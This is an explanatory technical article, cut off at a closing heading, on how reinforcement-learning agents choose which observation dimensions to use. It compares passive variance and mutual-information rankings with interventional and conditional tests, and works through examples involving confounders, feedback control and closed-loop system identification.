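# Choosing Observation Dimensions for Control: Passive Rankings and Interventional Tests

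## Background: control from measurements that do not all matter

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from rewards. At every time step, the agent receives a list of numbers, chooses an action and collects a reward. On a real machine, the list tends to contain everything the sensors measure, including vibration, daylight and the cycles of nearby equipment, and only some of it is relevant to the task. Observation selection means deciding which of these numbers the agent should receive. It resembles feature selection in statistics, but the agent's own actions help produce the data, so a measurement can be correlated with the actions without being affected by them.

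### One arm, fifty-six numbers

Reacher is a small example from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks that Tunyasuvunakool, Tassa and colleagues (2020) describe as part of the dm_control software. An arm with two joints has to bring its fingertip to a target at a random position. The action is two torques, one for each joint. The observation is six numbers, which MotrixLab's *Two-Joint Robotic Arm Control* lists for a port of the same task as two joint angles, two joint velocities, and the horizontal and vertical offsets between fingertip and target. In the Control Suite, the reward is 1 for each step the fingertip spends inside the target, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps.

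Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, made the task harder by adding fifty numbers to the original six inputs. Twenty-eight imitate real joint readings in scale, variance and temporal pattern. Sixteen are random drifts and oscillations. The last six track time within the episode and rise as reward typically does. The physics, target and reward are unchanged, and the agent is not told which six of its fifty-six inputs are the original ones.

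Each of the fifty-six numbers is an observation dimension. A policy is a rule that turns an observation into an action, or into probabilities over actions. The return is the total reward in an episode, so for this arm it lies between 0 and 1,000. The state is the information that, together with the action, determines the probabilities of what happens next. For the arm's own motion, the two angles and two velocities are enough.

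A distractor is an observation dimension that the task does not need. All fifty additions are distractors, and all fifty are also exogenous, meaning that they evolve without any influence from the agent's actions. Chitnis and Lozano-Pérez (2019), in *Learning Compact Models for Planning with Exogenous Processes*, write this condition as

P(next x | x, a) = P(next x | x)

where x is the exogenous part of the state and a is the action. Given x, the action adds nothing to the forecast.

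A mask determines which dimensions reach the learner. For the arm, a binary mask is a list of fifty-six zeros and ones. The software multiplies each measurement by its entry, so a zero in the mask sets that measurement to zero. *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces* (Senapati and Hanna, 2026) uses a soft mask, which gives each dimension a weight between 0 and 1. Experimenters who add the distractors by hand know the correct mask, called the oracle mask, and can compare other masks with it.

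### Why select at all

A perfect learner would need no mask. Chitnis and Lozano-Pérez maximise the policy's expected return minus λ times a quantity such as the number of variables in the mask or the planning time. When λ is zero, keeping every variable is always an optimal choice. The performance argument for selecting variables is therefore that extra inputs can hinder a learner with limited data, time and network size.

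Irrelevant measurements can severely impair learning. Liu, Cheng and Bogdan trained soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on the arm for 300,000 steps. It reached an average return of 925 with the six original measurements and 12 with all fifty-six. More data would not necessarily fix this. Senapati and Hanna analysed linear regression, where a model predicts an output as a weighted sum of its inputs, and proved that distractors can slow learning even when every update uses the exact average over the data distribution. Their proof covers only the linear case, but it shows that sampling noise need not be the only cause. Testing every possible mask is also impractical, because fifty-six dimensions allow 2⁵⁶ masks, about 7 × 10¹⁶.

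The other reason to select dimensions is interpretability, since a person can read a mask and check it. An engineer who finds a light sensor among the six chosen inputs of a robot arm can suspect a mistake before the robot moves. That mistake would be harder to find in the weights of a network with fifty-six inputs. Liu, Huang and colleagues, in *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization*, list "interpretable input for policies" among the benefits of sorting variables by their relation to actions and reward. A binary mask also guarantees that the policy cannot use an excluded dimension, whereas a soft mask does not, because the network can multiply a small weight back up. Even a correct binary mask does not show how the policy uses the inputs it receives.

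### Variance, mutual information and the Gaussian case

The simplest selection methods score each dimension from data that the agent happened to collect. The crudest score is the variance,

Var(X) = E[(X − E[X])²]

where E denotes an average. It measures how widely a number spreads around its mean. It depends on the units: converting a joint angle from radians to degrees multiplies its variance by about 3,283, though the arm moves exactly as before.

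Mutual information relates two variables:

I(X; Y) = E[ ln( p(X, Y) / (p(X) p(Y)) ) ]

The mutual information between X and Y measures how much, on average, learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. It is zero only if X and Y are independent, and changing the units of X or Y does not change it. Its unit is the nat when it is computed with the natural logarithm.

Conditional mutual information brings in a third variable:

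I(X; Y | Z) = E[ ln( p(X, Y | Z) / (p(X | Z) p(Y | Z)) ) ]

The conditional mutual information I(X; Y | Z) measures how much information Y adds about X once Z is known. It equals I(X; Y, Z) − I(X; Z), the information Y and Z together give about X minus the information Z gives alone. In control problems, X is usually the next value of a dimension, Y is the action and Z is the current state.

Estimating these quantities from data can be hard, but for two jointly Gaussian (normally distributed) variables with correlation r there is an exact formula:

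I(X; Y) = −½ ln(1 − r²)

Learning Y shrinks the variance of X from σ² to σ²(1 − r²). The uncertainty (entropy) of a Gaussian variable is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant, so learning Y reduces it by −½ ln(1 − r²). A correlation of 0.5 gives a reduction of 0.14 nats, 0.8 gives 0.51 and 0.99 gives 1.96. The sign of r makes no difference. The conditional version uses the same formula with the partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains after subtracting from X and Y what Z predicts linearly about each.

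### Seeing an action and setting it

Mutual information measures association, and two variables can go together though neither affects the other. Let A be the agent's action, D a distractor, and C a common cause of both:

```
        C
      /   \
     v     v
     A     D
```

C is a confounder. Suppose the arm's controller follows a schedule and pushes harder as the morning goes on, and one input is a light sensor by the window. C is then the time of day. We can infer from a strong torque in the log that it was late in the morning, so the room was probably bright. If someone overrides the schedule and picks the torque by tossing a coin, a strong torque no longer indicates the hour, and the torque has no effect on the light.

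The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for the second situation is do(a): someone sets the variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. On the graph, this intervention deletes the arrow from C to A and leaves the arrow from C to D in place. In symbols, with a sum over the possible values c of the confounder:

P(D | A = a) = Σ P(D | c) P(c | a)

P(D | do(A = a)) = Σ P(D | c) P(c) = P(D)

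The first line weights each hour by its probability given the observed torque, while the second weights each hour by how often it occurs, regardless of the torque.

Liu, Cheng and Bogdan use a Gaussian version of this graph, in which C has mean 0 and variance 1, and A and D each equal C plus independent noise. If each noise term has variance 0.25, A and D have a correlation of 0.8 and mutual information of 0.51 nats. Observing A = 2 raises the expected value of D from 0 to 1.6, but setting A to 2 leaves it at 0.

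The do-operator also gives "controllable" an exact meaning. In Liu, Cheng and Bogdan's definition, an observation dimension o lies within the agent's reach if, for some component of the action, some value u and some delay h of at least one step,

P(o at time t + h | do(a at time t = u)) ≠ P(o at time t + h)

The definition allows for a delay because some effects take several steps to arrive, passing through other variables on the way.

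### Does the action affect it, and does the task need it?

Controllability answers only one of the two questions that a designer might ask about a measurement. The other is whether the best policy needs it as an input. Liu, Huang and colleagues show with the example of driving a car that all four combinations occur:

| | The driver's actions affect it directly | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| The task needs it | speed, position, direction | weather, surrounding vehicles |
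| The task does not need it | music, air conditioning | remote scenery |

They assign variables to columns by whether the last action directly affects them. Under the definition with a delay, the surrounding vehicles would change columns, because other drivers brake or yield in response to the car. The weather would stay in the same column.

Whether a needed quantity counts as controllable can also depend on how an engineer chose to write the observation, as the robot arm shows. In the Control Suite version, all six measurements respond to the torques, including the offset to the target, which changes whenever the fingertip moves. The documentation of Gymnasium, a library of reinforcement learning environments, describes another two-joint arm, whose observation includes the target's own coordinates. The actions are again torques on the two joints, according to *Exploring reinforcement learning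 techniques for discrete and continuous control tasks* (2023), and no torque moves the target. Yet the arm cannot reach for the target without information about it. Gymnasium's arm also receives the offset, from which a policy could work out the coordinates using the joint angles, but without the offset the coordinates would be indispensable.

Some researchers have nonetheless treated the two questions nearly as one. In *Denoised MDPs*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) count information as useful only if it is both controllable and relevant to reward. Their example is a person who opens a curtain to let in sunlight. The weather affects how much light comes in, but opening the curtain is the best action in any weather, so the person does not need to check it. They acknowledge that a sailor should not ignore the wind. Wind changes which action is best, whereas the weather in the curtain example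 only adds to or subtracts from the reward. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves the general point that when the reward is the sum of an exogenous term and a term for everything else, a policy that is optimal without the exogenous term is optimal for the full task.

Chitnis and Lozano-Pérez give three conditions that together make it safe to drop a set of exogenous variables, without assuming such a sum. The variables must not enter the reward, must not influence the part of the state that the agent can affect, and must evolve independently of the exogenous variables that the agent keeps. For example, a household robot can ignore the weather when it does the laundry but not when it mows the lawn. *Sparsity in Partially Controllable Linear Systems* (2021) gives an example that violates the second condition, in which an uncontrollable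 variable influences the controllable ones and the optimal controller has to plan for and react to it.

Only some benchmarks can show whether a method confuses what the agent controls with what the task needs. On Liu, Cheng and Bogdan's arm, the six needed measurements respond to the torques and the fifty distractors do not, so selecting for either property gives the same dimensions. Senapati and Hanna added forty distractors to the same task and computed twenty of them directly from the agent's action, so even a perfect test of controllability would keep twenty dimensions that the task does not need.

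Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDreamer*, split the internal representation of a world model, a learned simulator of the environment, into four groups along the same two axes, controllability and relevance to reward. They feed the action only to the two "controllable" groups and predict reward only from the two "relevant" ones. The network's wiring determines which groups count as controllable, and they do not test what the actions change. Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026), in *CF-JEPA*, keep only the controllability axis. Their training data contain no rewards, they assume that visual distractors are uncontrollable, and they plan with the controllable part alone. When two coloured rectangles were added to the image of the Reacher arm, their model succeeded in 48% of trials, compared with 10% and 7% for two models without the split. They acknowledge that the approach cannot handle something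 that interferes with the task directly, such as an object that blocks the view.

Researchers have four main ways of choosing dimensions. The oldest, which also takes the least effort, is to rank them passively by their variance or by their mutual information with the recorded actions. A more careful method is to condition on the current state, or train a model to recover the action from successive observations, and keep the dimensions that still carry information about the action. Researchers who control the robot can randomise the actions and test whether each dimension responds. The fourth way is to train the mask together with the policy, so that the reward determines which dimensions are kept.

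## Ranking by variance or mutual information: the case for it and how it fails

A passive ranking scores each observation dimension from a log of past operation and keeps the highest-scoring dimensions. Computing variance takes a single pass through the data. Mutual information takes only slightly more computation under the Gaussian formula, which needs only the correlation between each dimension and each action. Le et al. (2025) list both among the standard scores for feature selection. Neither score requires a model of the machine or a policy that already works.

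These rankings are practical because they can often be computed from logs that already exist. Production plants, heating systems and water treatment works usually run under a controller, and their operators record data around the clock to monitor safety and performance, according to Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023). Switching the controller off is expensive, and an unstable process cannot run without one. Replacing the controller's actions with random ones would raise the same difficulties, but computing a ranking from the existing log does not disturb the process.

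Passive scores can also pick the right dimensions. If an action and a later measurement have no common cause, any dependence between them must come from the action's effect on the measurement. This is the case when a robot explores with randomly drawn torques. In the experiments of Liu, Cheng and Bogdan, mutual information picked mostly the right dimensions when no hidden cause acted on the controller. Even when there is a common cause, an analyst who only wants to forecast what the present controller will do next has no reason to prefer causes to correlates.

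### Scores for actions and scores for reward

Mutual information scores each dimension against a second variable, and the choice of variable determines what the score measures. It measures how strongly a dimension is related to what the agent does if the variable is the agent's actions, or to how well the agent does if the variable is the reward.

Mutual information is also symmetric, so a high score with the actions can arise in two ways. A measurement taken before the action may have influenced it, and a measurement taken afterwards may be its result. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Information-Theoretic State Variable Selection for Reinforcement Learning*, look for influences on the action. They train an agent on all the available variables and then compute, for each variable X,

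Φ(X) = H(A | all variables except X) − H(A | all variables)

where A is the action and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. They call the test Φ(X) > 0 the transfer entropy redundancy criterion. A variable passes if removing it makes the agent's actions harder to predict. Φ(X) is the conditional mutual information between X and the action, given every other variable.

Because the criterion scores each variable together with the rest, it can find variables that are informative only in combination. Suppose two readings are independent coin tosses and the agent acts exactly when they differ. Each reading alone has zero mutual information with the action, so a ranking that scores dimensions one at a time would discard both. Together they determine the action, and their joint mutual information with it is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Westphal and colleagues tested a harder case, a game in which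 the agent must compute a secret message from several keys mixed with decoys, and their method identified the real keys.

Duplicates cause the opposite problem, because the test can reject every copy. If a log contains the same joint angle in degrees and in radians, removing either one loses no information, so the test rejects both and the angle is lost. Westphal and colleagues prove that when no such redundancy exists, the variables that pass form the smallest set that describes the actions as well as the full set does. For the general case, they give an algorithm that searches the subsets of the rejected variables and restores what is missing. They prove that it finds the smallest set but call it "exceedingly computationally expensive". Fifty rejected variables, for example, have about 10¹⁵ subsets. A version that needs less computation assumes that groups of variables with the same information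 are always equal in size.

The guarantee is about the agent's actions, so its value depends on the policy that chooses them. The robot arm's learner barely scored when it used all fifty-six inputs. If that policy reacts to a distractor, the criterion will correctly keep the distractor, because the actions depend on it. The criterion will exclude a dimension that the policy ignores, even if the actions strongly affect it. The criterion also excluded random variables that Westphal and colleagues inserted into three standard control tasks, but distractors unrelated to anything else are the easiest to detect.

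Hachiya and Sugiyama (2010), in *New Feature Selection Method for Reinforcement Learning*, score state variables by their conditional mutual information with sequences of returns. Using returns instead of the immediate reward lets the score capture what they call implicit dependency. For example, the arm's joint velocities do not enter the reward at a given step, but they help determine whether the fingertip will be inside the target a moment later. Hachiya and Sugiyama approximate the conditional mutual information efficiently by least squares, and they demonstrated the method on simulated robot navigation. A high score shows that a variable and the return are statistically related, but it does not establish the reason.

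Castelletti et al., in *Tree-based Variable Selection for Dimensionality Reduction of Large-scale Control Systems*, find indirect influences by first selecting the variables that explain the reward, then the variables that explain those, and so on. On the arm, this procedure would select the offset between fingertip and target first, then the joint angles and velocities.

High mutual information does not ensure that a representation is good enough for control. Westphal and colleagues cite a proof by Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues that some representations learned with mutual-information objectives lose information the agent needs to learn an optimal policy.

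### A distractor that outranks the state

Liu, Cheng and Bogdan prove that mutual information with the actions can place a distractor above a dimension that the agent controls. Their construction takes the graph in which a hidden cause C drives both the action a and the distractor d, and adds the next state s, which depends on the action:

```
a = C + noise    (noise variance 0.1)
d = C + noise    (noise variance 0.1)
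s = a + noise    (noise variance 1)
```

C has variance 1, and the noise variances are one choice among many. The action and the distractor each have variance 1.1, and their covariance is 1, so their correlation is 1/1.1, or 0.91, and their mutual information is 0.88 nats. The next state has variance 2.1, of which the action contributes 1.1, so its squared correlation with the action is 0.52 and their mutual information is 0.37 nats. If only one dimension can be kept, ranking by mutual information selects the distractor, which the action cannot affect.

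If an experimenter draws the action at random, independently of C but with the same variance of 1.1, the distractor's score falls to zero and the state's score stays at 0.37.

These values are exact for the whole distribution, so a longer log would not correct the order. The state would rank first if the noise in its response had a variance below about 0.23. The construction shows that the error is possible, and that it becomes more likely when the distractor follows the hidden cause closely and the machine responds noisily.

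Timing also matters, because the construction measures the distractor at the moment of the action but the state one step later. If C took an unrelated value at every step, the distractor's next value would be independent of the action, and a selector that paired actions only with later measurements would reject it. But many hidden causes persist, as the time of day does. In Liu, Cheng and Bogdan's experiments, C has a correlation of 0.95 from one step to the next. With that value in the example, the mutual information between the action and the distractor's next value is 0.68 nats, still well above the state's 0.37.

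Some researchers exclude the problem by assumption. In *On Causally Disentangled State Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning based Recommender Systems*, Wang, Chen and Yao (2024) select variables from recorded transitions by their conditional mutual information with past recommendations, and explicitly assume no unobserved confounders. That is a strong assumption for a shop, because an approaching holiday can change both what the system recommends and what customers browse, and the holiday is a hidden cause unless the log includes the calendar.

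### Variance depends on the units

Ranking by variance would have correctly put the state first in this example, since its variance is 2.1 and the distractor's is 1.1. But recording the state in a unit twice as large would halve its values, which would reduce its variance to 0.525 and put the distractor first.

The robot arm's observation mixes angles, velocities and distances, which have no natural common scale. Standardising every dimension removes the dependence on units, but it also gives every dimension a variance of 1, so variance can no longer rank them.

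Variance takes no account of the actions, so a hidden cause does not distort a variance ranking the way it distorts one based on mutual information. Its errors arise instead because, as Liu, Cheng and Bogdan point out, a noisy, irrelevant sensor can have a large variance, while a quantity that the agent controls tightly has a small one. Even with sensible units, variance would not separate the arm's real joint readings from the distractors that imitate them.

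Ranking by variance is more defensible for an array of identical sensors, because their readings share units and a larger spread may indicate a stronger signal. Variance can also identify dimensions that never change, which can be dropped without loss as long as the log covers the conditions in which the agent will operate.

### The clock as a hidden cause

In any task with episodes, the time since the episode began is a potential confounder. The arm's torques may be large while it swings towards the target and small once it has arrived. A sensor that warms up during each episode and then levels off will give low readings when the torques are large and high readings when they are small. Mutual information ignores the sign of the relationship, so the sensor can score well.

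Liu, Cheng and Bogdan built their six reward-like distractors on this principle. Each combines random noise, an oscillation at the frequency of a walking gait, and a curve of the form 1 − exp(−κt), which rises quickly and then flattens. The distractors depend only on the episode time t and the noise, yet they have mutual information with any actions that drift over the episode.

Suppose an action and a distractor each rise steadily by one unit over an episode, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1. The drift contributes a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083, to each, and the noise contributes 0.01. Their correlation over the whole episode is 0.083/0.093, or 0.89, but it is zero among readings from the same time step of many different episodes. Comparing readings at the same time step is therefore an easy way to check whether a shared trend over time explains a high score.

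Recording more episodes does not help here, because the same ramp recurs in each one. If a reading instead drifts randomly, along a new path in every episode, it may correlate strongly with the torques in one episode by chance, but the correlation averages out over many episodes.

Rankings by reward have the same weakness. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step of a 1,000-step episode. At step t, the remaining return is 1,000 − t, so any clock predicts it perfectly. A ranking by dependence on the remaining return would put the clock first, even though knowing the time doesn't help the agent choose an action.

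Over weeks of training, the policy and its typical action also change, while sensors age and motors wear. Westphal and colleagues sample their data during training. A dimension that tracked training progress could therefore pass their criterion, since knowing how far training had advanced would make the actions easier to predict.

### How good control hides its own effect

In all these cases, a common cause creates dependence where the action has no effect. The reverse also happens: an action can have a strong effect and leave almost no dependence in the log. Consider a heating system that keeps a room at a constant temperature:

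T = w + h

h = −w + e

Here T is the room temperature, w is the influence of the weather, and h is the heating, each measured as a deviation from its average. The heating offsets the weather except for a small error e. Let w have variance 1 and e have variance 0.01.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives T = e. The heating and the weather both affect the temperature, but their effects cancel in the log, leaving only the error. The heating has a correlation of 0.1 with the temperature and −0.995 with the weather. Its mutual information is 0.005 nats with the temperature, which it controls, and 2.3 nats with the weather, which it cannot affect. No threshold can correct this, because any threshold low enough to keep the temperature also keeps the weather.

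The ranking gets worse as the heating gets better. With e of variance σ², the heating's mutual information is ½ ln(1 + σ²) with the temperature and ½ ln(1 + 1/σ²) with the weather:

| Variance of the error e | Standard deviation of the temperature | Nats shared with the temperature | Nats shared with the weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.048 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 2.3 |
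| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 4.6 |

Randomizing the heating would show that it affects the room temperature and not the weather. If h had the same variance of 1.01 but were independent of the weather, its mutual information with the temperature would be 0.35 nats, and with the weather zero. But the variance of the room temperature would rise from 0.01 to 2.01, which the occupants would notice, so the operator of a real building might prefer to rely on the log.

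The equation h = −w + e may look contrived, as if someone had tuned the heating to match the weather exactly. But a thermostat that never measures the weather produces the same pattern. Let it adjust the heating at a rate proportional to the temperature error, with k a positive constant:

dh/dt = −kT

Multiplying both sides by h and averaging over a long log turns the left side into half the average rate of change of h². This is zero in the long run because the heating does not grow without limit, so the average of hT must also be zero. The heating and the temperature are therefore exactly uncorrelated at any one moment, even though each drives the other.

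Correlating the heating with later temperatures hardly helps. Suppose the weather's correlation with its own past decays exponentially, and 99 times more slowly than the thermostat responds. The correlation between the heating and the temperature then stays below 0.1 at every delay, while the correlation between the heating and the weather is again −0.995. A passive ranking would therefore put the temperature below the weather, even though the temperature is both task-relevant and controllable, being the only measurement the thermostat uses and the one it controls.

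Such systems violate faithfulness, an assumption behind many methods for inferring causes from data. Kennaway (2020), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, paraphrases it as the assumption that where there is causation there must be correlation. The usual defence is that exact cancellation would be a coincidence, with probability zero if the strengths of the effects were random numbers. Kennaway replies that control systems, which occur throughout the life and social sciences, violate the assumption robustly because their function is to counteract disturbances.

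The defence is also weak statistically, because an analyst with a finite log cannot distinguish a tiny correlation from none, so a near-cancellation is as misleading as an exact one. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* shows that the set of distributions with near-cancellations has nonzero probability and can be surprisingly large.

*When Dependence Disappears* argues that dependence can also fade without any controller, because an action's effect may vary with the state and partly cancel when averaged over states. For example, an anticlockwise torque at the robot arm's shoulder pushes the fingertip left when the arm points up and right when it points down. If the arm points in every direction equally often and the torque has a fixed size, the torque's direction gives no information about whether the fingertip moves left or right, although it gives a great deal once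 the arm's position is known.

### Regression inside a feedback loop

Control engineers were writing about these problems by the 1970s, in the field of system identification, which estimates how a machine responds from records of its inputs and outputs. In the simplest case, an engineer wants to know the effect G of an input u on an output y while a controller with gain K is running:

y = Gu + v

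u = −Ky

The term v is an outside disturbance. The second equation alone implies y = −u/K, so every logged point lies on a line with slope −1/K. Regressing y on u returns that slope with a perfect fit, whatever G is. If K is 4 and G is 2, the estimated slope is −0.25, so its sign is wrong. The estimate is also −0.25 when the actuator is unplugged and G is 0. The mutual information between u and y is infinite in both cases because each determines the other.

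Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, show that correlation analysis and spectral analysis, which estimates the response at each frequency, can return the inverse of the feedback in this way. They credit the observation to Akaike and others. Enqvist, in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, gives a more general formula. If a changing set-point also moves the input, the spectral estimate is a weighted average of the true response and −1/K.

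A delay between input and output helps the engineer to separate the two directions of influence, but it may not be enough. Gustavsson and colleagues analyse a system of the following form, here with illustrative numbers:

y(t + 1) = 0.9 y(t) + 0.5 u(t) + noise

u(t) = −0.6 y(t)

Substituting the controller into the first equation gives y(t + 1) = 0.6 y(t) + noise. A model with a coefficient of 0.6 on the old output and no input effect therefore fits the log exactly as well as the true model. The engineer could resolve the ambiguity by learning the 0.9 from another source, but not by learning the controller's gain. Gustavsson and colleagues show that under a fixed, linear, noise-free controller, different systems can produce the same relation between inputs and outputs.

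An estimate can be wrong even when its estimated uncertainty is low. In a Linköping University exercise, students analyse 10,000 measurements from a system under feedback control whose true response they can look up. Spectral analysis at high frequency resolution produces a peak near 1 radian per second that is not in the true response, and the estimated uncertainty there is low. The peak comes from the noise, which the controller feeds back into the input.

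A better method can still recover the response from the same log. The students first fit a model that has the right order but does not describe how the noise evolves, and it differs greatly from the true system. A model that includes the noise dynamics comes very close. Ljung and Forssell (1999), in *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification*, trace the error to the correlation that feedback creates between the input and the noise, and show how to choose a noise model that avoids this error.

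The successful model was fitted with a prediction-error method, which chooses the model that best forecasts each output from earlier inputs and outputs. Gustavsson and colleagues show that these methods give correct estimates in several feedback cases, and that feedback does not necessarily make them less accurate. According to Enqvist, the data must contain enough variation, and the model must be flexible enough to describe both the machine and the noise. An engineer who uses these methods gives up the main convenience of a passive ranking, which is that it needs no model, and has to account for the system's past as well as its latest input.

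## Conditioning on the state, or recovering the action: when ordinary interaction data suffice

The students' successful model worked because it accounted for the system's past. Reinforcement learning researchers have pursued the same idea in two ways, by conditioning on the current state and by recovering the action from successive observations. They have proved that both approaches can reveal what an agent controls from its own data, under conditions that mostly concern how the agent chose its actions.

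### What the action adds once the state is known

In the heating system, conditioning on the weather reverses the misleading order. Over the whole log, the heating has almost no correlation with the room temperature because it offsets the weather. Among hours with the same weather, however, the heating varies by its small error e, and the temperature varies with it. Suppose e has variance 0.01 and draughts add noise of the same variance to the temperature. Given the weather, the heating and the temperature then have 0.35 nats of mutual information. The heating and the next weather reading have none, because e is unrelated to the weather.

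Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, measure the influence of the action A on S'_j, the next value of variable j, by

C_j(s) = I(S'_j; A | S = s)

where s is one particular state. To compute it, they take the distribution of S'_j under each action, measure how far it lies from the distribution averaged over all actions, and average these distances (Kullback–Leibler divergences). They evaluate the measure state by state because influence comes and goes: a robot arm can move an object on a table only when it is close enough to touch it. An observation dimension would qualify for the mask if its score is above zero in any state.

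Two propositions connect the measure to causes. By Proposition 1, when someone imposes a policy on the agent, the action has a direct effect on S'_j in state s exactly when the two are dependent given S = s. Proposition 2 extends the conclusion to other policies. If S'_j depends on the action under one policy, then at least two actions lead to different distributions of S'_j, so S'_j also depends on the action under any policy that can take both. If there is no dependence under a policy that gives every action a positive probability, there is none under any other policy.

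Ordinary data can replace the imposed policy if the observation contains the whole state and the agent chooses its action from that state plus independent noise. In that case

P(S'_j | s, a) = P(S'_j | s, do(a))

because, for a given state, nothing else can make the action and the outcome vary together. Every action must also have a positive probability in every state. A heating controller that matched the weather perfectly would always act the same way in the same weather, so the log would contain nothing to compare. A controller that comes close leaves little: if e has variance 0.0001, the heating and the temperature share only 0.005 nats given the weather. Better control still weakens the evidence, although the weather's own score stays at zero.

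The measure covers only one step. If an action affects a dimension only two steps later, through another variable, the dimension scores zero, even though it is controllable under the definition that allows a delay. The measure also describes states, not individual actions. An arm within reach of an object has influence over it even while moving away, since a different action would have moved the object.

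### Estimating influence with a neural network

In a continuous environment no state occurs twice, so an analyst cannot directly compare different actions in the same state. Seitzer and colleagues train a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution for S'_j. For each state, they draw 64 actions uniformly at random, feed them to the network, and compare each predicted distribution with the mixture of all 64. The agent executes none of these actions. The log only has to cover the same range of actions, because the network's predictions are unreliable outside it.

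They tested how well the score identifies the states in which an agent can influence an object. In 1DSlide, the agent moves along a line and has to knock an object into a goal zone. In FetchPickAndPlace, a simulated arm with seven joints handles an object on a table, and the state consists of 25 numbers. They compared their score with the entropy of the object's next position given the state, the attention weights of a transformer network, and the simulator's record of contacts. F1 in the table is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged states that are correct) and recall (the share of correct states that the method flags). It is computed at the best threshold for each method.

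| | 1DSlide, average precision | 1DSlide, F1 | FetchPickAndPlace, average precision | FetchPickAndPlace, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal action influence | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Entropy | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Attention weights | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Contacts | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The entropy score fails when an object moves unpredictably for reasons other than the action, and the contact record fails when the arm could touch the object but does not. For the seven-joint arm, the answers treated as correct were approximate. Seitzer and colleagues worked out how far the arm could move in one step from 133,000 starting positions and checked whether the object lay within that range.

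These results support the estimator more than its use for choosing observation dimensions. The experimenters named the object in advance, and neither task had a hidden cause acting on both the agent and the object. Seitzer and colleagues also report that deep networks sometimes fail to learn how actions relate to objects. The data must include states in which the agent can influence the object, and an untrained arm rarely reaches them. They addressed this by rewarding the agent for influence itself. With no other reward, it learned to grasp, lift and hold the object within 2,000 episodes.

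### From the action's effects to the reward's causes

*Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies conditional mutual information to every pair of variables. Its method, Causal Bisimulation Modeling (CBM), predicts the next value of variable i twice, once from the action and all current variables, and once from the same inputs without variable j. The average log ratio of the two predicted probabilities estimates the conditional mutual information. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, CBM draws an arrow from j to i. CBM uses the same test to find which variables influence the reward.

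CBM then selects variables by working backwards from the reward, as Castelletti and colleagues do, but with a conditional test at each step. An earlier method, Causal Dynamics Learning, kept the variables that the action can change and those that alter the action's effects. A self-driving car using that method would discard the traffic light, because the car cannot change the light and the light does not alter how the car moves. CBM keeps the light if the reward depends on it, and discards a controllable variable that does not affect the reward.

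Accurate arrows require accurate predictions, and contact is hard to model because an object stays still until the gripper touches it and then moves abruptly. An ordinary network tends to smooth over the jump. CBM instead trains a network to score candidate next values, with high scores for likely ones. Wang and colleagues found that an existing way of estimating conditional mutual information from such scores gave values that were too high, for two reasons. The part of the model meant to capture only what j adds also drew on the other variables, and when the next value was almost certain, the scores had such a narrow peak that random candidates nearly always missed it. CBM computes the added information as a difference between two scores, which addresses the overlap, and penalises scores that change steeply, which widens the peak.

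In a simulated task with movable blocks, CBM got 90.5% of the arrows right, compared with 87.5% for a version with ordinary predictions. Accuracy in choosing variables for picking up a block improved far more, from 53.2% to 95.7%. One false arrow can bring in an unnecessary variable and everything that influences it, so small errors in the arrows can cause large errors in the choice of variables. For this comparison, Wang and colleagues supplied the true causes of the reward.

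Like Westphal and colleagues' criterion, CBM could drop every copy of a duplicated measurement. Wang and colleagues also did not test the causal assumption. Twenty of their distractors were random combinations of the action's components and the other twenty were independent noise, so none shared a hidden cause with the agent.

### A hidden cause that persists

Seitzer and colleagues state that their method assumes a fully observed state, which rules out confounding between an action and its effect. In the construction by Liu and colleagues, the action and the distractor share a hidden cause C that persists from one step to the next. The action therefore gives information about the present value of C, which helps predict the distractor's next value. The current observation also gives information about C, but it is noisy, so the action still adds information.

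The Gaussian formula gives the size of the effect. With the values of the earlier example, the action shares the following information with the next value of each dimension:

| What the analyst conditions on | Nats shared with the distractor | Nats shared with the state |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| The current observation | 0.069 | 0.085 |
| All past observations and actions as well | 0.039 | 0.073 |
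| C itself | 0 | 0.048 |
| Nothing, but with random actions of the same variance | 0 | 0.37 |

Conditioning on the current observation removes nine tenths of the distractor's score and ranks the state first. But the distractor's score remains above zero, so a test for any dependence would still keep the distractor, given enough data. The correct ranking is also fragile, because the distractor would come first again if the noise in the state's response had a variance above about 1.24 instead of 1. Recording a longer history lowers the distractor's score but does not bring it to zero.

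Conditioning on C also weakens the true signal, because much of the action's variation comes from C. The more precisely an analyst accounts for C, the less variation remains for estimating the action's effect. Random actions remove the link to the distractor without this loss.

The problem disappears if C takes an unrelated value at every step, or if some measurement reveals it exactly. An engineer who suspects a particular cause can therefore add it to the log. Episode time is the easiest case. Once it is among the conditioning variables, the action provides no further information about Liu and colleagues' reward-like distractors. This remedy does not work for a cause nobody has thought of. A selector based on conditional mutual information did poorly in most of the harder settings of Liu and colleagues' benchmark, although hidden causes may not have been the reason.

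### Recovering the action

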